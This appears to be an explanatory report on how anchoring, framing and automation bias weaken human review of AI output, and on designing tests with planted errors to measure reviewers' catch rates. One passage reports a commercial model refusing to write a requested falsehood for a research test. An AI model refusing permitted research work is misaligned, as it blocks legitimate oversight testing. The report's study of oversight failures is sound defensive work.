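# Anchoring and framing effects in human review of AI outputs, and how to estimate their combined influence

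## What reviewers of AI output do, and what can bend their judgement

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. Engineers approve AI-written code, radiologists correct AI-drafted scan reports, and annotators (people who label data) accept or change the labels that a model suggests. The way a review is set up can change its outcome even when the output stays the same, and anchoring and framing are two ways this happens. In anchoring, a value or answer that reviewers see first pulls their later judgement towards it. In framing, the way someone describes a task or an output affects how reviewers judge it. Psychologists had described both effects by the early 1980s.

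Suppose an AI system has read a company's annual accounts and written a report on them for a bank that is considering a loan. The report makes 30 claims. A credit analyst has an hour to check them against the accounts, or two minutes per claim, and she clicks "approve" or "flag" for each one. Three of the claims are wrong. One is that group revenue grew by 12%, when the true figure is 7% and the 12% belongs to a single division. Another is that the auditor raised no concerns, when a note near the end of the accounts records one. The third is that energy prices caused a fall in profit, when the accounts never mention energy prices.

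A reviewer misses an error when she approves a wrong claim, and raises a false alarm when she flags a correct one. Her catch rate is the share of wrong claims that she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that she flags. Both rates matter, because a reviewer who flagged every claim would catch every error but wouldn't help anyone tell which claims were wrong.

Much of her performance will depend on what she knows about accounts, but some will depend on choices other people made before she started. The software shows her the AI's claim before she has looked anything up. Her manager has told her to check the figures. The screen highlights certain passages, has a label for who or what wrote the report, and puts "high confidence" next to some claims.

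### Anchoring and framing

The standard account of anchoring comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People often estimate an unknown quantity by starting from some initial value and adjusting it, but "adjustments are typically insufficient", so the final estimate stays too close to the start. In one demonstration, participants watched the experimenters spin a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

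An anchor can also come from a person's own half-finished work. In the same paper, high-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the sequence ran upwards from 1 and 2,250 when it ran downwards from 8. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted the result upwards, but by far too little. A reviewer's quick first impression of a report could work the same way, so hiding the AI's answer would not remove every anchor.

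An AI's claim, unlike a number on a wheel, usually carries information. The system in the example gets 27 out of 30 claims right, so an analyst who leans towards its answers will mostly be leaning towards the truth. She makes a mistake only when she relies on the three wrong claims as much as on the correct ones.

The classic source on framing is Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, which defines a "decision frame" as a person's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies that go with a choice. Their respondents, mostly students, imagined a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, with a two-in-three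 chance that all 600 would. These were the same two programmes described in terms of deaths, but only 22% took the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

That result is convincing because the two versions are, in their words, "effectively identical". A consistent chooser would not switch with the wording, so the switch shows that something has gone wrong even if nobody knows which programme is better.

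"Check the figures" is an example of scope framing, which is framing by what someone tells the reviewer to check. It changes the reviewer's task but not the report. If the analyst studies the tables and never reaches the auditor's note, she has done what her manager asked, and she has not contradicted herself as the respondents to the disease problem did. Scope framing therefore has to be judged by how the instruction affects the errors the bank cares about, including those her manager did not think to name, rather than by consistency. The same instruction may well help with one sort of error and hurt with another.

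The psychology is different too. Tversky and Kahneman explained the disease result by attitudes to risk, since people tend to play safe when a choice is about gains and to gamble when it is about losses. An instruction to "check the figures" involves no gamble. The 1974 paper has a closer precedent, in a passage on how people judge frequency. Most people wrongly think that more English words begin with *r* than have *r* as their third letter, because words are much easier to recall by their first letter. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that "different tasks elicit different search sets", and what people find depends on where the task leads them to look. The passage is about searching memory, so applying it to searching a document is an analogy, though one that is easy to test.

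A source label, which states who or what produced the output, falls somewhere between the two. Writing "AI-generated" at the top of the report changes only the description, much as "saved" and "die" did. But if the bank's AI drafts contain more errors than its human ones, the label is informative, and it is sensible for a reviewer to flag more readily on seeing it.

### From an influence to a missed error

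It helps to distinguish what someone shows or tells the reviewer, how that affects the reviewer's thinking, and the result of the review. Discussions of bias tend to conflate these, and "anchoring" can refer to any of them. The loan report gives an example of each combination.

| What the analyst sees or hears | What may happen in her | What may come of it |
|---|---|---|
| "Revenue rose by 12%", before she opens the accounts | Too little adjustment: growth feels a bit lower than that, but 12% seems near enough | She misses the wrong figure |
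| "Check the figures" | Selective search: she reads the tables and skips the notes | She misses the auditor's concern |
| "High confidence" beside a claim | Saved effort: she gives it ten seconds in place of two minutes | She misses the invented cause |
| "AI-generated, may contain errors" | A lower flagging threshold: she needs less suspicion before she flags | She catches one more error, or flags a correct claim that reads oddly |

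Saving effort is probably the simplest of these processes and may be the most common. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes the automation researcher Linda Skitka and her colleagues as saying that automated cues make people less likely to put effort into finding other information. Reviewers who have two minutes per claim cannot avoid saving some effort.

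The pairings in the table's rows can vary. A "high confidence" tag might also narrow the analyst's search, and an early look at the AI's answer might save her the trouble of working out her own. The result also doesn't reveal the process. Suppose she approves the 12%. She may have started from it and adjusted too little. She may have searched the accounts for "12%", found it on the page about the division, and stopped. Or she may not have looked at all. The log shows "approve" in every case, but the obvious remedies differ: holding back the AI's figure until she has her own, making her look for evidence against the claim, or giving her more time. An experimenter can set the influence and count the results directly, but has to infer the process in between from evidence such as the time the analyst took or the pages she opened.

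### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Writers on AI review often describe the same failures under other names, such as automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older definition in a discussion of hiring software, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The older definition covers commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it.

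Approving the 12% would be a commission error. If the AI's report had left out a pending lawsuit and the analyst failed to notice, that would be an omission error. Her screen could not record it, because there would be no claim to flag. Any review that works claim by claim has this limitation unless reviewers can add claims as well as remove them.

Bengio and colleagues say the bias can arise when users overlook signs of an error or believe the machine's judgement is better than their own. They also point to a general preference for mental shortcuts, which they call a strong predictor of the bias. Its size and persistence, they add, seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Fluent prose could make the bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that a generative model's assured language conveys more confidence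 than the content deserves, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, describes confirmation bias as "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence", in favour of something a person already believes or is merely considering. It can occur without a personal stake. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then tried only further runs of even numbers, all of which would get a "yes" even if the rule were that the numbers go up.

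A reviewer who treats the AI's claim as the hypothesis can fall into the same hole. What a piece of evidence is worth depends on the likelihood ratio:

P(evidence | claim is right) ÷ P(evidence | claim is wrong)

The analyst searches the accounts for "12%" and finds it. She would have found it whether or not the claim was right, because the AI took the number from the division's page. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and she has learned almost nothing from the search, although it will have felt like a check. Looking up the line for group revenue would have shown her whether the claim was right.

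The three biases are fairly easy to distinguish in theory. Anchoring depends on what came first, and the source can be a machine, a colleague or the spin of a wheel. Automation bias depends on the source being a machine, and it can operate even when the machine's answer arrives last. Confirmation bias depends on what the reviewer already favours, which may be her own view rather than the AI's. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* contrasts a clinician who gives too much weight to evidence for her own presumed diagnosis with one who accepts the machine's diagnosis and stops looking. A reviewer of the first kind may reject a correct AI claim, so confirmation bias can cause false alarms as well as misses.

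Anchoring and automation bias overlap in practice, and researchers disagree about how. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, treats anchoring as a facet of automation bias. Bengio and colleagues list anchoring on the first suggestion and favouring confirming information among the shortcuts that slow, deliberate thinking can counteract, and they say that dealing with such shortcuts may reduce automation bias. On that reading, anchoring looks more like a cause of automation bias than a part of it. If anchoring is one of the reasons people over-rely on machines, an estimate that adds the anchoring effect to the automation bias effect counts some missed errors twice. It is safer to estimate the effect of things an organisation can change, such as when the AI's answer appears or how the label is worded, and to use the names of biases only to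 explain the results.

A remedy for one bias can also worsen another. Asking the analyst to commit to her own figure before she sees the AI's is a natural defence against anchoring. But Nickerson also reports that people who have taken a position tend to defend it, so committing first could make her slower to accept a correct figure from the AI.

### What depends on these checks

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a "critical—and perhaps final—safeguard". They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. People review a large and growing volume of AI output. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites Google's statement that AI now generates 75% of the company's new code, which its engineers then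 approve.

Reviewers' decisions also feed back into AI systems, because developers train models on labels that people have checked. If an annotator lets a wrong suggestion through, it can be used as a correct answer in training. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had more favourable attitudes to AI. Such errors are worse for training than random noise because they all lean towards what the model already produces.

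Some reviews are, or soon will be, required by law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, including some used in recruitment. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. Amendments made in 2026 delay the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products.

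Requiring awareness is a modest demand, because the analyst could know all about automation bias and still approve the 12%. Article 14 does not mention anchoring, framing or confirmation bias, and it sets no catch rate. Its most concrete safeguard applies to remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing, migration, border and asylum uses. Both people still start from the match the system proposed, so they may share an anchor, which would make the second check less useful than it seems.

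Regulators will have trouble telling whether such oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules on human involvement, and argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle such requirements. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for designers, including whether the interface reduces automation bias and whether overseers see several alternative outputs or a single prediction. A provider could answer all these questions in writing without knowing how many errors its reviewers miss.

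## Building a test that shows what reviewers miss

The most direct way to find out how many errors reviewers miss is to give them outputs that contain known errors and count how many they flag. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares this kind of empirical testing with checklists, which take far fewer resources but can make oversight look effective when it isn't.

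Airports already run such a test every day. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require. Software inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag, and screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test. These fictitious items are planted errors, in this report's terms. The share that screeners spot is their catch rate, but only an experiment can show what raises or lowers it.

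### Setting up the experiment

Suppose the bank wants to know whether a reassuring description, such as "this system performed very well in testing", makes its analysts miss more errors. It takes 100 claims from AI-written loan reports, and two accountants trace each one to a line in the company's accounts. They correct any errors, then write a false version of every claim. Each analyst sees 80 true claims and 20 false ones, and the software randomly picks which 20 are false for each analyst. If the same 20 were false for everybody, the bank could not tell whether analysts had noticed an error or just disliked an oddly worded claim.

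The false versions should contain different kinds of error. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) are designing a test of how well people work with AI. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, they plant two kinds of error that earlier studies found to be common in machine-written summaries: statements the source does not support, and omissions. The bank can include omissions only if its screen lets analysts add claims. Peh and colleagues also recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that a reviewer who flags everything odd will raise false alarms.

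Next, the software randomly assigns each analyst to the reassuring description or a neutral one, which serves as the control, and shuffles the claims. To measure the effect of seeing the AI's answer at all, the bank would need another group that works from the accounts alone. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025) included such a group in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, a quiz experiment with 196 students. Students without the chatbot got 39% of the questions right, compared with 68% or 69% for those who had it, even though the chatbot was wrong 30% of the time. Because a group without AI has no claims to flag, the bank would have to compare final answers instead of catch rates.

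For every claim, whether the analyst approves or flags it, the software should record her decision, how long it took and how confident she was. It should also record what she did before deciding. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of people using AI that could be wrong. All 18 looked at whether people relied on the AI, but only six looked at whether they checked its answers and two at whether they were sceptical. They recommend measuring these separately, and distinguishing attempted checks from successful ones.

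The time people spend searching is a useful but ambiguous measure of how thorough they are. Becker and colleagues found that people took longer to declare that a display held no target when the researchers had mixed in extra displays with known targets, which suggested a more thorough search. But in a later eye-tracking experiment, the extra displays did not change how many items people inspected.

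### Why accuracy alone misleads

Suppose reviewer A read the neutral description and reviewer B the reassuring one.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct claims flagged | 8 of 80 | 3 of 80 |
| Catch rate, H | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.10 | 0.0375 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 87% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Threshold, c | 0.38 | 0.89 |

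B has higher accuracy than A, even though she misses ten errors and A misses six. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so B's five fewer false alarms outweigh her four extra misses. An analyst who approved all 100 claims without reading them would score 80%, or 98% if only 2% of the claims were wrong.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to the oversight of AI. In this model, each claim arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong claims tend to arouse more than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, since some true claims look odd and some false ones look fine. The model treats the groups as two bell curves of equal width, and the reviewer flags any claim whose suspicion exceeds her threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the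 curves, in standard deviations. The threshold, which many papers call the criterion, is her cut-off measured from the midpoint between the peaks:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas follow from setting the midpoint between the two curves at zero, which centres wrong claims on d′/2 and correct ones on −d′/2. The share of each curve above the threshold c then gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the same formulas and notes that a positive c is conservative, meaning that a reviewer needs more suspicion before flagging a claim.

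For A, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.81 and c is 0.38. For B, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.0375) is −1.78, so d′ is 1.78 and c is 0.89. The two reviewers tell errors from correct claims about equally well, but B has to be more suspicious before she flags a claim. If B kept her sensitivity and adopted A's threshold, she would catch about 14 errors and wrongly flag about 8 claims, as A does.

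Suppose a third reviewer, C, also catches 10 errors but wrongly flags 16 correct claims. Her c is 0.42, close to A's, but her d′ is only 0.84. B and C have the same catch rate but need different help. Changing the description, or explaining what a missed error costs the bank, might be enough for B. The same changes would only lead C to flag more claims, whether correct or incorrect. She needs more time, better access to the accounts or more training.

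A high threshold is not a fault in itself. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best one, expressed as a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable a given level of suspicion should be for a wrong claim than for a correct one before the reviewer flags:

β* = [P(correct) ÷ P(wrong)] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)]

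With 80 correct claims and 20 wrong ones, the first bracket is 4. Under the equal-width model, a reviewer's actual likelihood ratio is e to the power d′ × c, which is about 2.0 for A and 4.9 for B. If we ignore the value of right decisions, A's threshold would be ideal if a miss cost the bank twice as much as a false alarm. B's would be ideal if a miss cost slightly less than a false alarm, which is hard to believe of an auditor's warning. If a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm, even A would be too lenient on the AI. Her best threshold would catch about 18 of the 20 errors but also wrongly flag about 28 of the 80 correct claims.

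*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar separation without the bell curves. It divides a person's lost score into losses from following the AI too often or too rarely and losses from following it in the wrong cases. The method needs each person's own answer from before they saw the AI's, which researchers also need to calculate the weight of advice.

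If a reviewer catches all 20 errors, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so d′ and c have no finite value. Peh and colleagues correct for this by adding a half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors, which gives 20.5 ÷ 21, or 0.976. The other common rule replaces a perfect rate with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of errors. This gives 0.975, so the choice of rule hardly matters with 20 errors.

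The larger problem is that 20 errors are too few to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 14 of them could have a true catch rate from about 48% to 86% (95% confidence interval), and for B the range is about 30% to 70%. These ranges overlap, so the two reviewers in the table could easily have the same true catch rate. Before attributing the gap to the reassuring description, the bank would need to see it across dozens of analysts in each group.

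### Planted, natural and staged errors

Natural errors are the ones an AI system makes by itself. They have a realistic mix of types and subtlety, but experts have to find them first, and the errors experts miss are likely to be the ones reviewers miss too. The answer key then lists these errors as correct claims, so a reviewer who flags one is scored as raising a false alarm. Planted errors avoid this problem only if the surrounding text has no other errors, which is why the bank's accountants had to check all 100 claims.

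In a staged-output design, researchers prepare the "AI" output themselves, and participants believe that a working system produced it. Researchers can then show every participant identical text, with errors of a chosen kind in chosen places. Pak and colleagues made their chatbot seem real by having it pause for half a second or more and then display its answer one word at a time. They had prepared the answers with commercial chatbots between December 2023 and January 2024. For the wrong answers, they asked for plausible falsehoods, such as an encyclopedia-style entry crediting Hearst Castle to an invented Italian immigrant. The researchers chose the 30% error rate, so it does not indicate how often any model is wrong.

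Getting a model to state falsehoods on request may be harder now. In October 2026, Peh and colleagues told a then-current commercial model to state something false about the test materials. It refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planted error. They now let the model reply normally and have a program insert the error afterwards. This keeps the model's real style, but also any mistakes of its own, which someone then has to find and mark.

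A staged test can only show how people handle the errors its designers thought to include. If a bank bases its planted errors on AI failures from 2023, it might measure how well its analysts catch mistakes that its current system no longer makes. It is safer to collect recent errors from the system under review and model the planted ones on those.

### Errors that need knowledge

Even reviewers who look in the right place can miss an error if they don't understand what they are looking at. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite, reports an annotation experiment in which people checked staged AI readings of emissions tables from company reports. They caught 82% of misspelt or altered values and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the annotation rules to spot. One value was correct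 for a technical reason that few knew, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

These reviewers would have looked good on a test containing only altered digits and very poor on one containing only rule violations. Combining the two into a single catch rate also hides effects. If a new screen layout helps people notice things, it will raise the catch rate for altered digits but may do nothing for rule violations, so the combined rate will understate the layout's effect on altered digits. It is better to plant enough errors of each kind to report their catch rates separately.

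Researchers can find out which kind an error is by showing it to a few people from the same pool, pointing to the relevant passage and asking whether the claim is right. If these people still cannot tell, they lack the necessary knowledge, and changing the order, wording or layout of the review is unlikely to help much.

### How common the errors should be

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. It adds that the effect also affects trained radiologists and security officers.

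*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. A and B in the table differ in the same way. If the bank's reassured group saw fewer errors than its neutral group, the rarity of errors could produce the same effect that the bank was trying to detect from the description.

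The average is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data. The shift was also larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time without feedback, the threshold moves the other way, and people count more borderline cases as part of the rare category. Reviewing claims is more like sorting than searching, and reviewers seldom hear whether they were right, so the direction of the effect should be measured in each office.

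Researchers also disagree about the cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of these misses to drifting attention. Inattention is hard to distinguish from a high threshold using the formulas. If A read only five claims in every seven and approved the rest unread, she would catch 10 errors and wrongly flag about 6 claims. Her c would rise to 0.72 and her d′ would fall only to 1.44. The time she spent on each claim would be better evidence of whether she had read it.

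Planting errors in real work makes errors more common, which can change the catch rate the test is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one condition, they added 50 displays that all contained a T, raising the overall share to 25%. The students then found more of the Ts in the original 250. In further experiments, the researchers linked the gain to how common the targets seemed, and found that it depended on how often the extra displays contained that particular target. An office that plants wrong figures may therefore overestimate how many wrong figures its reviewers normally catch, and learn little about whether they notice missing warnings.

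Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found the same sort of influence on a commercial labelling platform, where 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images. People received feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the remaining images. Individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of these when cancerous cells also made up 20% of the feedback images. They missed fewer but raised more false alarms when cancerous cells made up half of the feedback images.

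Adding reviewers does not always solve the problem. In an earlier laboratory task that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students who knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. A majority vote improves on individuals only when each is more likely than not to be right, and these students were, on average, slightly more likely to be wrong about a cancerous cell.

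Testing at the error rate that reviewers see in practice takes a long time. If 2% of claims are wrong, an analyst has to check 1,000 claims to see 20 errors, which takes 33 hours at two minutes each. The bank could instead give 100 analysts 50 claims each, with one error in each set. This would fairly estimate the catch rate for the whole group, though not for any one analyst. If the bank has to use more errors than that, it should use the same number in every condition. The comparison between descriptions will then be fair, but the catch rate may be higher than in everyday work.

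### Faults that spoil a test

The main argument for giving each description to a separate group is that reviewers who guess the purpose of a test may change how they behave. Analysts who saw the reassuring text on Monday and the neutral text on Tuesday would soon work out what the bank was testing, and some would try to help. Pak and colleagues used separate groups partly for this reason, and told participants they were in a usability test. However, separate groups need many more people, because differences in ability between analysts add noise that would cancel out if each analyst were compared with herself. A reasonable compromise is to vary the kind of error within each analyst's set of claims, where variety is natural, and to vary the description between analysts.

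Participants can also recognize planted errors by a difference in writing style, or because one appears on every page. They may also get help from a chatbot. When Peh and colleagues gave their model a draft containing errors together with the source, it corrected all of them in every run. Someone who takes the test at home with a chatbot could therefore get a near-perfect catch rate that reflects the chatbot's ability rather than their own.

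Claims without a clear right answer distort the test's results. If two accountants disagree about whether a claim is misleading, an analyst who flags it has not clearly made a catch or a false alarm, and scoring it either way changes both d′ and c. Test designers should remove such claims before the test begins, because removing them afterwards makes it tempting to drop inconvenient ones. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that some of the harms regulators care about, such as unfairness, have several definitions that cannot all hold at once. It may be impossible to write an answer key for those harms.

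Studies can use different names and denominators for the same kind of error, so both need checking before rates are compared. Pak and colleagues count accepting a correct AI answer as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm, which this report calls a miss. They report false-alarm figures of 0.25 for a neutral-sounding chatbot and 0.20 for a polite one. Their table describes these as proportions of trials, and the quiz scores make sense only if that means all 30 questions. The chatbot was wrong on nine of the 30, so on that reading participants accepted about 83% of its wrong answers in the neutral group and 67% in the polite group.

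## Measuring the pull of the AI's answer

A catch rate records whether a reviewer let a wrong figure through, but not how far the AI's figure had moved her own estimate. To measure that movement, researchers ask for her estimate before she sees the AI's and again afterwards. They usually summarise it as the weight of advice, the fraction of the gap between her first estimate and the AI's that she closes:

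weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the bank's analyst skims a company's accounts and guesses that exports make up 40% of its sales. The AI's report gives 60%, and she settles on 50%. She moved 10 points of a 20-point gap, so her weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her 40% and 1 if she had adopted the AI's 60%. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Soll and Larrick in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. They also cite a study by Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou in which family doctors judging cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate.

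An AI's answer can cause a reviewer to miss an error even if it shifts her own estimate only partway. Suppose an analyst flags any growth figure that differs from her estimate by more than 3 points. Her rough calculation puts revenue growth at 7.5% and the AI claims 12%, a gap of 4.5 points, so she should flag the claim. If the AI's figure pulls her estimate halfway, to 9.75%, the gap shrinks to 2.25 points and she approves it.

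### Where the measure breaks down

If the analyst's first estimate equals the AI's, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. If the two estimates are close, a small revision can produce a large weight. For example, an analyst who starts at 59, sees 60 and ends at 62 has a weight of 3. The weight is negative if the analyst moves away from the AI's answer. An analyst who starts at 40, sees 60 and drops to 30 has a weight of −0.5.

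Many researchers set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which hides how often people move away from the advice or overshoot it. Others use a formula based only on distances, which divides the size of the reviewer's move by that size plus her remaining distance from the AI's answer. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it loses the direction of the move. The analyst who retreated from 40 to 30 would score 0.25, the same as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's answer, to 45.

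The estimated weight also depends on how researchers combine many judgements. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting study, calculated the weight people gave to advice in two ways. Averaging individual weights, after dropping gaps below five units and clipping values to the range from 0 to 1, gave 0.44 for a human expert's advice and 0.41 for a personal AI's. A regression gave 0.55 for both.

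A simple regression that fits one weight to all the judgements gives each of them influence in proportion to the square of its gap. If a reviewer ignores the AI when its answer is 5 points from hers, but moves 14 points towards it when the gap is 20, her individual weights are 0 and 0.7, which average 0.35. The regression gives (5 × 0 + 20 × 14) ÷ (5² + 20²), or about 0.66. Neither figure is wrong, but a bank that compared one team's average with another team's regression could conclude that the teams behave differently when only the calculation differs.

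Weight of advice makes little sense for yes-or-no judgements, where nobody can move halfway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two alternatives: how often people's answers match the AI's, and how often they switch from their own answer to the AI's. Matching is easier to record, but it includes cases where the person would have given the same answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only the cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's, and sorts them by who was right:

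| First answer | AI's answer | What the person does | Name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Incorrect self-reliance |

This scheme leaves out errors that the analyst and the AI make independently. If both misread the same footnote, the analyst will approve a wrong claim without having relied on the AI. The bank still misses the error, so a low over-reliance rate does not guarantee a high catch rate.

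### How much weight the AI deserves

Moving towards the AI is often sensible. Suppose that neither the analyst nor the AI tends to guess too high or too low, that their errors are independent, and that the errors have standard deviations of 10 points for her and 5 for the AI. If she puts weight w on the AI, the variance of her final error is:

(1 − w)² × 10² + w² × 5²

The best weight is the one that makes this as small as possible. Setting the slope to zero gives:

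best w = 10² ÷ (10² + 5²) = 0.8

If the analyst gives the AI's answer a weight of 0.8, her final error has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. With a weight of 0.5 it is 5.6, which is worse than the 5 points she would get by copying the AI. Splitting the difference gives too much weight to her own guess, though it may look prudent.

Rosbach and colleagues cite a view that giving independent, well-intentioned advice a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational. On this calculation, that is true only when the reviewer and the adviser are about equally accurate.

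The answer also depends on the other assumptions. If the AI's estimates were 10 points too high on average and the analyst had no way of knowing this, the AI's typical error would be larger and the best weight would fall to 0.44. If instead neither tended to guess high but their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight would rise to 1. Averaging in her own estimate would then add nothing, because she would tend to be wrong in the same direction as the AI and by more.

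A bank can estimate these quantities from a sample of claims with known answers, provided its analysts record their own figures first. But the best weight is an average over many claims, so a reviewer could give every AI figure a weight of 0.8 and still accept many of the errors she was there to find. She helps most by noticing when the AI deserves much less weight than usual.

### When following advice counts as anchoring

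Researchers disagree about whether an AI's influence on people's answers is anchoring. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) treated it as anchoring in *Deciding Fast and Slow* and predicted that people would depart from a wrong AI answer more often if they had more time.

In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts, such as past failures and hours of study. A simple statistical model supplied the AI's prediction. The researchers told participants that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases to match. They then reversed eight of its correct predictions among the 36 test cases, so only 58% of the predictions shown in the test were right. Each participant worked through four blocks of cases, with limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per case in a random order. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions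 when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

That is a large gain, but it may apply only to that kind of error. In the other 28 cases, participants rejected about 10% of the AI's predictions, regardless of how much time they had. The accuracy figures imply that seven of those 28 predictions were the AI's own mistakes. Even if participants had rejected only wrong predictions, they would have caught only about 40% of the seven. The reversed predictions were probably easier to spot because the facts contradicted them.

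The second experiment had 479 workers and an AI that lacked three of the ten facts. The researchers again described the AI as 85% accurate, although its accuracy on the test was 60%. One group worked without the AI, and the other four saw its predictions under different time limits. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone with 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time, while people who had the same time and saw the AI's prediction were right 37.5% of the time. Across all the cases, however, every group scored between 61% and 62%, because people with the AI did better than those working alone when it was right.

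Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects that the participants were behaving reasonably. They had heard that the AI was 85% accurate, and the practice cases had confirmed it. He argues that the AI's prediction was evidence they had good reason to trust, unlike the arbitrary starting point given by the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel.

Rastogi and colleagues' own model helps to show the force of this objection. They describe a person's belief as a product of odds, each raised to a power:

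odds of a pass = (odds from the facts)^α × (odds from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

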